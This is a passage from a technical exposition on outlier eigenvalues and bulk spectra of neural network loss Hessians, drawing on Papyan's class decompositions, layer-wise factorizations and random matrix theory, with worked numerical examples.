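which is exactly the sample's contribution to H_o. (It is the Fisher matrix again, with the average over drawn labels written out.) A picture of a cat thus contributes its actual gradient and also the gradients it would have if its label were "dog" or "truck".

The decomposition uses the fact that, for any group of vectors with total weight w and mean m, the weighted sum of their outer products is w·mmᵀ plus the spread around the mean. Papyan (2018), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, pointed out that H_o is a weighted sum of outer products of gradients, with no mean subtracted. A group of similar gradients therefore produces one large eigenvalue from its mean and many small ones from its spread.

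Now put all the gradients with true class c and label k into one group, with weight w_ck and mean g_ck. For each true class, average g_ck over the competing classes k ≠ c to get the class mean g_c, with weight w_c. Applying the fact at both stages gives

H_o = Σ_c w_c g_c g_cᵀ + Σ_c Σ_{k≠c} w_ck (g_ck − g_c)(g_ck − g_c)ᵀ + Σ_c w_cc g_cc g_ccᵀ + S,

where S is the spread within the groups. This is the version in Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*. From left to right, the terms are the class part, the cross part, the true-label part and the within-group part.

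The class part contains K vectors, so it has at most K non-zero eigenvalues. In the cross part, each true class has K − 1 differences, but their weighted sum is zero, which leaves K − 2 independent ones. That makes K(K − 2) in total. The true-label part adds no new directions. For every sample the K gradients, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero, so

w_cc g_cc = −w_c g_c,

and g_cc points exactly opposite to the class mean. With ten classes, the means therefore account for at most 10 + 80 = 90 eigenvalues. Papyan's description allows K² = 100, with K(K − 1) of them in the smaller group, but the last ten are missing from the plots because they are below 10⁻⁴. By this identity they are exactly zero.

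### Three classes with numbers

To see why the class part is larger than the cross part, take the output layer of a three-class network. Its weights turn a feature vector h, the activations of the last hidden layer, into three outputs. Suppose that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05. For a sample of class 1, the gradient for label k is (π − e_k)hᵀ:

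| Label | π − e_k | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.9 |
| 2 | (0.9, −0.95, 0.05) | 0.05 |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.05, −0.95) | 0.05 |

The gradients for labels 2 and 3 have the mean (0.9, −0.45, −0.45). Training on either wrong label would lower the output for class 1, and the mean keeps this shared component. Its squared length is 1.215, so with the combined weight of 0.1 it contributes 0.1215. The two gradients differ from the mean by (0, −0.5, 0.5) and its negative, and these differences contribute 0.1·0.5 = 0.05. The gradient for the true label lies along the same line as the mean and adds 0.0135, which brings the total along that line to 0.135.

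If the three classes have perpendicular feature vectors of length one, their contributions don't interact. Each class holds a third of the samples, so three eigenvalues are 0.135/3 = 0.045 and three are 0.05/3 = 0.017. The other three are zero because of the softmax.

In general, when the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, the large eigenvalues are Kπ times the small ones, where π is the probability of the correct class. The ratio is 2.7 here and 9.9 for ten classes with π = 0.99. More classes therefore make the K outliers easier to tell apart from the K(K − 2) smaller eigenvalues.

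To illustrate the bulk, we can add a fourth feature with zero output weights that is 0.2 on half the samples of each class and −0.2 on the other half. This adds three eigenvalues, two at 0.0037 and one at zero. Each further feature of this kind, if it varies independently, adds another two at 0.0037 and leaves the larger eigenvalues unchanged. This matches what Sagun and colleagues saw when they added neurons.

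### K or K − 1

Perpendicular features are a special case. After a ReLU, all activations are nonnegative, so the features of different classes usually point in similar directions. The table shows how the non-zero eigenvalues in the three-class example, without the fourth feature, change with ρ, the inner product between the unit feature vectors of any two classes.

| ρ | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.068, 0.046 (twice), 0.025 |
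| 0 | 0.045 (three times), 0.017 (three times) |
| 0.9 | 0.087 (twice), 0.0045, 0.0024 (twice), 0.0017 |

At ρ = 0.9, the number of outliers has fallen from K = 3 to K − 1 = 2, and the next eigenvalue is 19 times smaller. The eigenvalue that is no longer an outlier is 0.045·(1 − ρ), and its eigenvector is the sum of the three class means. When the features are almost the same for all classes, the class means nearly cancel in this sum, because the vectors π − e_k used to form them add up to zero.

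This may explain a disagreement about the overall mean. Papyan attributes the largest outlier to it, with K − 1 smaller ones. A 2026 paper, discussed at the end of this section, predicts that the direction of the overall mean has the smallest outlier. In the output layer either can be true, because the eigenvalue for the overall mean is the largest at ρ = −0.5 and well below the two outliers at ρ = 0.9.

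### Measurements on large image classifiers

The counts from 2017 were for networks with thousands of parameters. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, used iterative methods to repeat them on VGG11, a convolutional network with 28 million parameters, trained on standard image datasets. The spectra again had a bulk and roughly as many outliers as classes. H_o had outliers at nearly the same values as H_L, while H_f had no outliers and contributed most of the bulk.

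Papyan found that H_f never became negligible, although Sagun and colleagues had suggested that it would once the residuals were unrelated to the network's second derivatives. On CIFAR-10, H_o grew during training, peaked at about the time the training error stopped falling quickly, and then shrank until it was negligible next to H_f. So H_o isn't necessarily a good approximation to the whole Hessian, even though the outliers come from it.

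The class means also predict the sizes of the outliers. The K × K matrix of inner products between the class means has the same eigenvalues as the class part. Papyan computed these eigenvalues and compared them with the top K eigenvalues of H_o across three architectures, three ten-class datasets and 20 sample sizes. The predictions were close. They can't be too high, because the omitted parts of H_o have no negative eigenvalues, so adding them back never lowers an eigenvalue.

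Papyan's 2020 paper tests the decomposition by subtracting one part at a time from H_o. For VGG11 on CIFAR-10, with 136 images per class:

| Part subtracted | What disappeared from the spectrum |
|---|---|
| Class part | The ten outliers |
| Cross part | A small group of eigenvalues below the main bulk |
| Within-group part | The main bulk |
| True-label part | Nothing visible |

In this network the eigenvalues of the cross part were smaller than the bulk, so they weren't outliers in the usual sense. In Papyan's general scheme they lie above the bulk. Their position depends on how much the samples of a class differ from one another. The two groups separated with more training and came together with more samples.

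### One layer at a time

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Hessian*, explain the outliers without grouping samples by class. They study the diagonal block of the Hessian that belongs to one layer of a ReLU network. For a single sample, this block is exactly

M ⊗ hhᵀ,

where h is now the layer's input and M is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's output. They conjecture that the average of this product over the samples is close to the product of the averages, E[M] ⊗ E[hhᵀ]. The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the products of the two matrices' eigenvalues, so each factor can be studied separately.

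E[hhᵀ] is often close to rank one, because activations after a ReLU are nonnegative and have a large mean. Across the networks and datasets that Wu and colleagues tested, the mean's contribution was on average 12 times the largest eigenvalue of the covariance. When E[hhᵀ] is close to rank one, the top eigenvalues of the layer's Hessian are those of E[M] multiplied by a constant. The top eigenvectors, reshaped to match the weight matrix, should then also be close to rank one, and Wu and colleagues found that they were.

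Wu and colleagues prove that E[M] has about K − 1 large eigenvalues for the first layer of a wide two-layer network with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Roughly, this is because B has rank K − 1 and is nearly the same for every sample at initialization. For each sample, M is W₂ᵀBW₂ with the rows and columns of inactive neurons set to zero. Because different neurons are inactive on different samples, the average has additional nonzero eigenvalues, but these are small when the layer is wide. If every neuron is active on a random half of the samples, the large eigenvalues are about 1 + M₁/(K − 1) times as large as the others, where M₁ is the number of hidden neurons. With ten classes, this ratio is about 23 for 200 hidden neurons but only about 3 for 20, so a small untrained network may have no clear gap.

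The theorem alone doesn't give K − 1 outliers in the layer's Hessian; the inputs also need a large mean. If the inputs are Gaussian with zero mean and equal variance in every direction, E[hhᵀ] is a multiple of the identity, so each large eigenvalue of E[M] appears once per input dimension. With 64 input dimensions and ten classes, that gives 9·64 = 576 large eigenvalues, which is also the full rank of H_o in the 64–30–20–10 network under cross entropy.

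In the three-class example, the approximation is close at ρ = 0.9, predicting 0.086 for the two outliers against the exact 0.087. At ρ = 0 it predicts six equal eigenvalues of 0.031, but the exact values are three at 0.045 and three at 0.017. Averaging the two factors separately discards the link between a sample's features and its predicted class, and that link separates the class part from the cross part. Wu and colleagues' explanation therefore works best for strongly overlapping features, and Papyan's is needed when the classes are well separated.

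Wu and colleagues report several cases in which the pattern weakens or disappears:

- With batch normalization, which subtracts the mean of each neuron's values, E[hhᵀ] is no longer close to rank one and the outliers are less distinct.
- In the early layers of deep networks, the inputs are further from rank one and the eigenvalues of E[M] are less concentrated.
- After training on random labels, the gap is absent, although it is present at initialization and after training on the true labels.

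The failure with batch normalization suggests a reason for the tanh results in the table of counts. Tanh activations can be negative, so their mean is often small, and a layer whose inputs have a small mean should not have a distinct set of K − 1 outliers. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### When the features are free

*Unifying Low Dimensional Observations in Deep Learning* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) derives the eigenvalues exactly in a simplified model, the unconstrained-feature model. This model treats the lower part of a network as flexible enough to give each training sample any feature vector. Training adjusts these features directly, along with the weights of a few linear layers on top, and weight decay applies to both.

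With squared error, balanced classes, layers at least K wide and weak enough weight decay, the best solution has a simple form, which researchers call deep neural collapse. All samples of a class share one feature vector at every layer, and the vectors of different classes are perpendicular and equally long. For a layer below the last, the Hessian block is

AᵀA ⊗ E[hhᵀ],

where A is the product of the weight matrices above the layer. After collapse, each factor has K equal non-zero eigenvalues, so the block has K² equal eigenvalues. Each eigenvector combines the mean of one class at the layer's output with the mean of a class at its input, and there are K² such pairs. Everything else is exactly zero, because samples of the same class no longer differ.

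For ten classes this gives 100 outliers instead of ten. When the weight decay is weak, the block for all L linear layers together also has 100 equal leading eigenvalues, each L times as large. *Depth, Not Data* finds the same number and the same factor L in balanced linear networks with ten non-zero singular values. The class part still has K eigenvalues and the cross part K(K − 1), but all of them are equal. Subtracting either part removes only that part's eigenvalues, so Papyan's subtraction test can identify the two groups even when no gap separates them.

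Under cross entropy the sizes do differ. When the weight decay is weak, the leading eigenvalues of a layer's block are as follows, with β the largest:

| Eigenvalue | Number | Number for ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 1 |
| β(K − 1)/K | K − 1 | 9 |
| β/K | K² − 3K + 1 | 71 |

This reproduces the pattern of one largest outlier, K − 1 slightly smaller ones and a lower group. Together they make (K − 1)² outliers, or 81 for ten classes. For three classes, the sizes of the three levels relative to the largest are 1, ⅔ and ⅓. The example above gives 1, 0.69 and 0.37 at ρ = −0.5, which is the inner product between collapsed features in this model when K = 3. The values differ slightly because the example used a probability of 0.9 for the correct class instead of nearly 1.

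The model describes only the end of training in a network with far more capacity than the data need, so it leaves out much of what happens in a small network. Under cross entropy, the collapsed solution is a critical point with no negative curvature, but other solutions have a lower loss. The theorem for the full Hessian also assumes that the number of linear layers on top goes to infinity and vastly exceeds the number of layers below them. Garrod and Keating tested a more ordinary 20-layer convolutional network with four linear layers added. On MNIST, the predicted eigenvectors of a middle linear layer became almost exact during training, while the agreement on CIFAR-10 was noisier.

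### Untrained networks, regression and unbalanced classes

In an untrained network, the K − 1 outliers depend little on the true classes. The predicted probabilities are nearly equal and the features overlap strongly, so the gradient for label k is almost the same for every sample. The K gradients add up to zero, so they span only K − 1 directions. In Papyan's experiments on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, the group means clustered by label early in training and by true class later, from about epoch 10 in one network and epoch 18 in another.

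*Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) finds K outliers, rather than K − 1, before training. Its theory assumes that the inputs come from K equally common Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres. If the clusters are distinct enough, the Hessian at random initialization has one outlier eigenvalue, repeated K times. When all the weights start at zero, the cluster centres determine the outliers' eigenvectors. These outliers reflect structure in the inputs, which training has not yet connected to the labels.

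Regression is a clearer exception. Arjevani describes networks with a single output in which the number of outliers grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. If the number of outliers followed the number of outputs, there would be only one. The layer-wise factorization may explain this, since with centred inputs a single large eigenvalue of E[M] would appear d times. Arjevani also finds further clusters of eigenvalues away from zero whose number does not depend on the number of labels.

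Unbalanced data can hide outliers. Each class enters H_o in proportion to its share of the samples, so a rare class has a small class mean term. Suppose the shares in the three-class example, with perpendicular features, are 60%, 39% and 1%. The class eigenvalues become 0.081, 0.053 and 0.0014. Adding the fourth feature puts bulk eigenvalues at 0.0046 and 0.0028, both larger than the rare class's eigenvalue, so that class no longer has an outlier. Two eigenvalues of the cross part, 0.030 and 0.020, now lie between the two remaining class outliers and the bulk, so counting by the largest ratio between successive eigenvalues would give four outliers. Networks usually assign a lower probability to the correct class when that class is rare, which makes its eigenvalue a little larger. If that probability were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the rare class's eigenvalue would rise to about 0.004, still no higher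 than the bulk. The sizes of the outliers also depend on the class shares under squared error, where Singh and colleagues tie the largest eigenvalue to the share of the largest class.

### A count from 2026

Vigna and Bontemps (2026), in *Hessian Surgery*, argue that there are K − 1 outliers for K classes. They took a version of ResNet-50 (a convolutional network with 23.6 million parameters) pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and computed ten eigenvalues of the Hessian. The first eight fall from about 829 to 20.5 and are clearly outliers, since the median eigenvalue in the bulk is about 0.013. The ninth is about 0 and the tenth is −1.1. They count the ninth as a borderline case, which brings the total to K − 1 = 9.

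The method could hardly have found more outliers, because its ten Lanczos steps give only ten Ritz values, which also have to represent the bulk and the negative eigenvalues. Two of the ten were near or below zero, which left eight for outliers. The estimate also used only 128 images, about 13 per class. The nine-dimensional space of leading eigenvectors differed from the one computed with 512 images by an average angle of 24°, and the largest eigenvalue varied by a factor of about 1.5 between runs. The figure of 99 outliers for CIFAR-100 comes from theory rather than a count.

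They also moved the weights 20 steps in directions perpendicular to the nine leading eigenvectors and found that the loss changed by less than 0.001. This is weak evidence about the number of outliers, because a random direction in a space of 23.6 million parameters is almost perpendicular to any nine directions anyway. If the directions had not been made perpendicular to the leading eigenvectors, the eight outliers would still have raised the loss by only about 0.0002 on average over the same distance.

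Computing the exact Hessian eigenvalues of a small network on its whole training set would better show whether the gap comes after the ninth eigenvalue, the tenth or somewhere else.

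## Random-matrix predictions of the bulk and of when outliers appear

In the last section's example, a class with 1% of the samples had no outlier because its eigenvalue was smaller than some of those in the bulk. To predict when this happens, we need to know how far the bulk extends. We can estimate this with random matrix theory by replacing parts of the Hessian with matrices that have random entries and calculating the smooth density that their eigenvalues approach as the matrices grow. In this section, "bulk" means that density.

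### From random entries to a density

Take a symmetric p × p matrix whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance s²/p. The calculation works with the function

G(z) = the average of 1/(z − λᵢ) over all the eigenvalues λᵢ,

which contains the same information as the eigenvalues themselves. When p is large, G is almost the same for every such matrix, and removing one row and one column barely changes it. Comparing the matrix with and without that row and column leads to

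G = 1/(z − s²G).

This is a quadratic equation for G, and its solution contains the square root of z² − 4s². Between −2s and 2s the root is imaginary, and the density there is proportional to its magnitude. The graph of the density against z is half an ellipse, which is why it is called the semicircle law.

The Marchenko–Pastur law is the equivalent for covariance matrices. Draw N samples of d independent numbers with mean zero and variance one. The true covariance is the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1. The eigenvalues of the covariance computed from the samples instead spread out between

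(1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², where γ = d/N.

With four samples per dimension, γ is 0.25 and the density runs from 0.25 to 2.25. If there are fewer samples than dimensions, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero.

### A random matrix for each part of the Hessian

Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, applied these laws to the two parts of the loss Hessian under squared error. H_o is an average of outer products, like a covariance matrix, so they modeled its eigenvalues with a Marchenko–Pastur law, with γ equal to the number of parameters divided by NK. H_f can have eigenvalues of either sign, so they modeled them with a semicircle law. If the average eigenvalue of H_o is scaled to 1, s² is the mean squared residual.

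To add the two parts, they assumed that H_o and H_f are independent, so that the eigenvectors of one have no preferred direction relative to those of the other. There is then a simple rule for the sum. Write g for the value of G at z, and solve for z instead of g. The semicircle law gives z = 1/g + s²g and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives z = 1/g + 1/(1 − γg). For the sum of the matrices, the terms after 1/g add up:

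z = 1/g + 1/(1 − γg) + s²g.

This is a cubic equation for g, and its solution gives the density of H_L.

The cubic equation predicts how large the residuals must be before the loss has negative curvature. At γ = 0.25, the smallest eigenvalue of H_o is 0.25 and the most negative eigenvalue of H_f is −2s. If these two eigenvalues shared an eigenvector, H_L would have a negative eigenvalue once s² exceeded 0.016. If the eigenvectors of the two matrices are unrelated, the equation gives a threshold of 0.087, more than five times higher. Above this threshold, the share of negative eigenvalues grows as the 3/2 power of the excess loss, because the eigenvalue density rises as the square root of the distance from its edge. Pennington and Bahri's simulations supported this power for critical points with few negative eigenvalues.

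The independence assumption is hard to defend because H_o and H_f come from the same weights and samples. *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning* (2021) lists independence between a network's inputs and its weights among the "strong simplifying assumptions" behind both laws.

The model also gets the zero eigenvalues wrong. With 1,088 training images, the 64–30–20–10 network has γ = 0.25, so the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that no eigenvalue of H_o is zero and that all lie between 0.25 and 2.25 times the average. If the network is linear, the rank formula gives 2,080 zeros, and the other 640 eigenvalues must average 4.25 times the overall average. With all 60,000 MNIST images the law is even less accurate, because it predicts that every eigenvalue lies within 14% of the average. The semicircle law also predicts no group of zero eigenvalues, although at most 900 of the 2,720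 eigenvalues of H_f are non-zero in the linear network.

*Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (Baskerville, 2023) plots a semicircle beside Hessian spectra of a fully connected network and a logistic regression on MNIST. The measured spectra have a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so they look nothing like the semicircle.

Random matrix theory predicts the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues better than it predicts the overall shape of the spectrum. In a random symmetric matrix, neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other, so very small gaps are rare. Only about 0.8% of the gaps are less than a tenth of the average gap, compared with 9.5% for independent random numbers. Baskerville reports that the gaps in real networks' Hessians follow the random-matrix pattern, in several architectures and on tasks other than image classification. But a spectrum of any overall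 shape can have the same pattern of gaps after rescaling, so this agreement doesn't help predict where the eigenvalues lie.

### Random weights in one hidden layer

A better approach makes only the weights and inputs random and keeps the structure of the network. *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network* (Pennington and Worah, 2018) does this for H_o under squared error. The network has n inputs, n hidden neurons and n outputs, so it has 2n² weights. The inputs and weights are Gaussian, with variance 1/n for the weights, and H_o is the average over unlimited data.

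For a linear network, half the eigenvalues are zero and the rest fill the interval from 0 to 8. Both results agree with the earlier formulas. The rank is q(r + K − q) = n², so half of the 2n² eigenvalues are zero. Each nonzero eigenvalue is the sum of a squared singular value of W₁ and one of W₂, and for these random matrices the squared singular values lie between 0 and 4.

With a non-linear activation f, the density no longer touches zero. Its smallest eigenvalue is

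E[f(x)²] − (E[f′(x)])²,

where x is a standard normal variable and f has mean zero. This is the variance of the activation that remains after subtracting the best linear fit, so it is zero only if f is linear. The density has a spike at this value and another at a slightly larger one.

| Activation | Lower spike (smallest eigenvalue) | Upper spike | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 8 |
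| Scaled error function (S-shaped, like tanh) | 0.086 | 0.312 | 7.51 |
| ReLU, shifted to mean zero | 0.267 | 0.733 | 6.38 |

As an activation gets closer to linear, both spikes move toward zero. This supports the earlier explanation of why the linear rank formulas work for tanh with small weights. For the shifted ReLU, the smallest eigenvalue is still about 1/24 of the largest, so Gaussian inputs don't reproduce the tiny additional eigenvalues seen with ReLU on MNIST. This fits the suggestion that the MNIST images are partly responsible for those eigenvalues.

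However, a density can't show every zero eigenvalue. The rescaling of ReLU neurons gives H_o only n zero eigenvalues out of 2n². This fraction is 0.4% at n = 128 and shrinks toward 0 as n grows.

Pennington and Worah's predictions matched simulated networks of width 128 over most of the spectrum. At the low end, the simulated densities for widths of 16, 32, 64 and 128 approached the prediction slowly, and Pennington and Worah warn that small networks may be a poor guide to large ones there. The formula may therefore poorly predict the smallest eigenvalues of a network with 20 or 30 neurons per layer.

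### When an outlier separates

Neither model so far has any outliers. The standard way to add one is the spiked covariance model, in which the data have variance ℓ > 1 in one direction and variance 1 in all the others. For linear regression under squared error, the covariance matrix of the inputs is the whole loss Hessian, so this model is also the simplest example of a Hessian with an outlier.

Leave the special direction out, and let μ₁, …, μ_N be the eigenvalues of the N × N matrix of inner products between the samples, divided by N. Putting the direction back gives an eigenvalue λ outside the bulk if

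the average of 1/(λ − μᵢ) equals 1/ℓ.

The left side is largest when λ is at the right edge of the bulk, where it equals 1/(1 + √γ), and it falls toward zero as λ moves away. The equation therefore has a solution only if ℓ is larger than 1 + √γ. The outlier is then at

λ = ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)).

With γ = 0.25, the density ends at 2.25 and the threshold is 1.5:

| True eigenvalue ℓ | Largest eigenvalue computed from the samples | Squared cosine between its eigenvector and the true direction |
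|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 5.31 | 0.93 |

A true eigenvalue of 2 is smaller than the largest eigenvalues that sampling noise produces, but it still gives an outlier because the noise raises it to 2.5. A true eigenvalue of 1.2 does not affect the largest eigenvalue or its eigenvector. The change at 1.5 is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. More samples lower this threshold, which is 1.1 with 100 samples per dimension.

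The table also shows that the cosine grows gradually from zero. This depends on the shape of the bulk's edge. The squared cosine is

1/(ℓλ·A), where A is the average of 1/(λ − μᵢ)².

The Marchenko–Pastur density falls to zero like a square root at the edge, so many μᵢ lie close to the edge and A becomes infinite as λ approaches the edge. If a density falls to zero faster than linearly, A stays finite, and the outlier's eigenvector already points partly along the true direction when the outlier leaves the bulk. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) establishes this rule for several classes of random matrices.

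### Clusters of data and the start of training

The spiked model becomes a model of classification if the inputs come from Gaussian clusters, as in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*. The paper studies a linear classifier trained with cross entropy on k clusters, one for each class. The cluster centres are perpendicular unit vectors, and the noise has variance 1/Λ in every direction, so the clusters are distinct when Λ is large. As in logistic regression, H_f is zero.

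If all the weights start at zero, every class has probability 1/k. The block of the Hessian for one class's weights is then the average of xxᵀ multiplied by (k − 1)/k². Along a cluster centre, the inputs have a mean square of 1/Λ + 1/k, which is 1 + Λ/k times the noise variance. Substituting this for ℓ in the spiked model gives outliers when

Λ > k√γ,

which is the threshold in the paper.

The paper's simulation used three classes, Λ = 3, 20,000 dimensions and 80,000 samples. These give γ = 0.25 and ℓ = 1 + 3/3 = 2, the same values used above. Multiplying by (2/9)·(1/3) puts the end of the bulk at 0.167 and three outliers at 0.185.

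Training immediately separates these three equal outliers. In the block for class 1, one eigenvalue grows and its eigenvector turns toward the centre of cluster 1, while the other two eigenvalues shrink. To first order, the bulk doesn't move. The paper proves this for the start of training with very small steps. Simulations after n/5 and 3n/5 steps, where n is the number of samples, show the outliers separating as predicted. If Λ is slightly below the threshold, there may be no outlier at first, but one can appear after a short period of training.

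Small random starting weights can also produce outliers whose eigenvectors point along the weights and are perpendicular to every cluster centre. Counting outliers in an untrained network can therefore overstate how much structure the data contain.

At later stages of training, the theory needs only the inner products among the weight vectors and cluster centres. For three classes, these form a 6 × 6 matrix, whatever the input dimension. The equations then give the full density and all the outliers, with at most six on each side of the bulk. The theorem assumes a Hessian computed on fresh data, because the weights depend on the samples used to train them. In simulations, the spectra looked much the same when the Hessian was computed on the training data.

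### Extra neurons at initialization

Outliers can also appear to the left of the bulk, where they mark directions in which the loss bends downward or curves least. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, study these outliers in networks that output the average of their hidden neurons' squared pre-activations. A "teacher" network with p* hidden neurons generates the targets, and a "student" network with p hidden neurons has random, untrained weights. The paper asks how many samples per input dimension are needed for the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue of the student's Hessian to point partly toward the teacher's weights. The loss is squared error divided by a + y, where y is the target and a is a positive constant that limits the influence of extreme targets.

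Adding student neurons usually lowers the required number of samples. When p is very large, though still small compared with the number of inputs, the threshold is

p*(a + 1)/2 samples per input dimension.

For one teacher neuron and a = 1, this threshold is one sample per dimension. As a approaches zero, it falls to one half, the known limit for recovering any information about such a teacher. The curvature at a random student can therefore reveal the teacher with as few samples as the best possible method needs.

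With many student neurons, the transition is discontinuous. The eigenvalue density falls to zero exponentially fast near the bulk's left edge, so there are almost no eigenvalues there. In a finite matrix, the lowest bulk eigenvalue therefore lies above the theoretical edge by roughly 1/log d, where d is the number of inputs, compared with about d^(−2/3) for an ordinary square-root edge. Leaving out constants, the two gaps are about 0.14 and 0.01 for a thousand inputs, and 0.07 and 0.0001 for a million.

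The outlier can therefore separate well before the predicted threshold. Annesi and colleagues tested this with one student and one teacher neuron, choosing values of a that gave each kind of transition. The prediction was accurate for the continuous transition and clearly too high for the discontinuous one. They derived the thresholds using non-rigorous methods from physics, so much of the evidence for them comes from the simulations, and no realistic simulation is large enough to reach the limit in the discontinuous case.

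### A negative outlier before feature learning

The thresholds so far hold when the weights are independent of the data or the Hessian is computed on fresh samples. Montanari and Wang (2026) remove this restriction in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. They study a one-hidden-layer network with Gaussian inputs, train only its first layer, and compute the Hessian on the same samples that gradient descent used. The target depends on the input only through a few directions, which the network has to find.

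Gradient descent finds some of these directions within a few steps because the gradient points toward them. Others are hard to find. For example, if the target is z², where z is the input's component along one direction, then z and −z have the same target, so the average gradient contains no information about that direction. Montanari and Wang prove that when the dimension is large, the weights remain almost perpendicular to such directions after any fixed number of steps.

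They then calculate the Hessian's eigenvalue density along the training path and find that it is the same as if the weights were independent of the data. This is because each gradient step uses the data only through a few vectors. Given these vectors, the remaining data are still Gaussian, apart from a low-rank correction, which can create outliers but cannot change the limiting density.

When there are enough samples per dimension, the correction produces a negative eigenvalue below the bulk, with an eigenvector that points partly along a hard direction. With fewer samples, the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues contain no information about the hard directions. In wide networks, the negative eigenvalue comes from the σ″ blocks of H_f, unlike the positive class outliers, which come from H_o. The theorems require an activation with a continuous second derivative, which excludes ReLU.

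For a single neuron with the smooth activation GELU and the target z², the predicted threshold is about 6.0 samples per dimension. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, gradient descent began to find the right direction at about that point. The best known algorithm needs only 0.5 samples per dimension, about a twelfth of what gradient descent needs from a random start.

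The theory also accounts for a delay in learning. With 17.5 samples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its starting value. The neuron turned toward the right direction only later, and the gap between the two losses closed. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. Montanari and Wang attribute it to the time gradient descent takes to move away along the negative direction. This time increases as the number of samples approaches the threshold. They prove when the negative outlier exists, but they support its link to later learning with a heuristic argument and simulations.

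*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to critical points, again for the task of recovering a direction from squared measurements. It derives the condition for an isolated eigenvalue at saddles, or at critical points with a given loss. The calculation requires the joint distribution of predictions and targets at those points.

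### The spectrum at a minimum

Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026), in *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, calculate the eigenvalue density after training. In a tree-committee machine, each hidden neuron receives a separate part of the input, and only the first-layer weights are trainable. The student has the same architecture as the teacher that produced the targets, and training minimizes squared error with weight decay.

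For this network, G satisfies another cubic equation. Its coefficients depend on the number of samples per parameter, the activation, and a few averages over the minima, such as the length of the weight vector and its overlap with the teacher's. A separate calculation gives these averages, so one can predict the spectrum from the task and the architecture without measuring a Hessian. Both calculations use the replica method, which is standard in physics but not rigorous.

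Annesi and colleagues compared the predicted density with that of networks with 2,000 parameters and 20 hidden neurons, trained by gradient descent. The prediction fitted very well when the teacher's output was a number. When the output was a class label, the prediction fitted well with few or many samples but was slightly off in between, where the minima form a complicated hierarchy of clusters. This discrepancy is probably because gradient descent takes extremely long to settle there.

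In this middle range, the left edge of the density lies exactly at minus the weight-decay strength, the lowest value possible at a minimum, because weight decay adds its strength to every eigenvalue of the full loss. So even with weight decay, the full loss has directions with almost no curvature at such a minimum.

With class labels and many samples, the simulated spectra also had 20 eigenvalues to the left of the bulk, one for each hidden neuron. Their eigenvectors aligned strongly with the teacher's weights. The calculated density doesn't include these eigenvalues because their share of the spectrum, 1% here, goes to zero as the number of inputs grows. Finding them would take a separate outlier calculation, like the one for the spiked model.

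### Fitted and derived models

Some random-matrix models include the outliers by assumption. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, model the Hessian computed on a small batch as the sum of a true Hessian, which has a few large eigenvalues, and random noise. They then fit the model to outliers measured at different batch sizes.

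In a simple version of the model, the noise follows a semicircle law from −2s to 2s. A true eigenvalue θ larger than s then appears at θ + s²/θ, and a smaller one stays hidden in the noise. With s = 1, a true eigenvalue of 2 appears at 2.5 and one of 0.8 stays hidden. If a larger batch reduces s to 0.5, the eigenvalue of 0.8 appears at 1.11, just outside the edge at 1. The model therefore explains why outliers shift, appear or vanish as the batch size changes. It doesn't explain why the true Hessian has large eigenvalues or how many there are, because it assumes both.

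The results on Gaussian clusters, feature learning and tree-committee machines largely answer this objection. In each case, the eigenvalue density follows from the data distribution and the particular network, without any fitting. The positions of the outliers also follow for the clusters and for feature learning. None of these results requires Pennington and Bahri's assumption that H_o and H_f are independent.

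But they require Gaussian inputs and a single trained layer. In the 64–30–20–10 network, most of the zero eigenvalues exist because changes in one layer can cancel changes in another, which cannot happen when only one layer is trained. Pennington and Worah's linear network has such zeros, but its weights are random. None of these calculations gives the complete spectrum of a classifier with several trained layers, which has both a peak at zero and about ten outliers.

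### How large the matrix has to be

Even a correct limit can be of little use for a small matrix. In the spiked example with γ = 0.25 and a true eigenvalue of 2, the outlier lies 0.25 beyond the end of the density. Its position also varies from one dataset to another, and a standard formula gives the size of this variation:

| Dimensions | Samples | Typical variation of the outlier (standard deviation) |
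|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 256 | 0.15 |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 0.009 |

With 20,000 dimensions, the outlier is unmistakable. With 64, the number of pixels in the example network, it is usually visible but can come close to the edge of the bulk. With four, the variation is more than twice the outlier's distance from the edge, and there are only three other eigenvalues to form a bulk.

This supports Arjevani's objection about the network with 18 parameters. The gaps in its spectrum must have some other cause, which may also operate in large networks. If so, random matrix theory would predict only which of the resulting eigenvalues rise above the sampling noise.
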